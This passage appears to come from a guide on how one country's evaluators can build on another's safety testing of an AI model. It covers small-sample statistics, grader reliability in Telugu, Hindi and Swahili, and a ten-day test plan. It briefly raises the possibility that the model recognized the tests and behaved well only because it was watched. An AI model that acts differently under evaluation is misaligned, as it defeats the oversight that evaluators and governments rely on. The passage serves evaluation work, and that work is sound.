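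| The model took no forbidden action in 200 office tasks | Treats the question as open | The model may have recognized the tests |
| A considers the risk acceptable | Makes its own judgment | A was answering to a different government |

The second row shows how a small sample can miss a capability. If the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, a model with a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each attempt would fail all 20 of A's attempts about 12 percent of the time, but all 50 of B's only about 0.5 percent of the time.

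B has good reason to use human graders for the third row. Adan and colleagues note that the automated graders in the Network's exercise on agents were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Like the stability study that a hot country requests for a foreign medicine, this test is one that nobody abroad is likely to do.

B could build a few tasks from its own ministries' real files and software, which might be harder for the model to recognize as a test. Repeating the 200 office tasks would waste B's time. B could also ask whether A or the developer has looked at the model's internal signals. If neither has, B should tell its government that bad behavior has not been ruled out.

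B might spend one day on the version check and transcripts, two on the industrial attacks and four on tests in its own language. It should keep the last three for subjects that A's report does not mention, including features that the developer considers routine. On day ten it could advise the power companies to prepare for better attacks, and advise the ministries to use the model for drafting but not to let it send payments yet. If the developer updates the model six weeks later, B should rerun a small part of its own tests before it repeats that advice.
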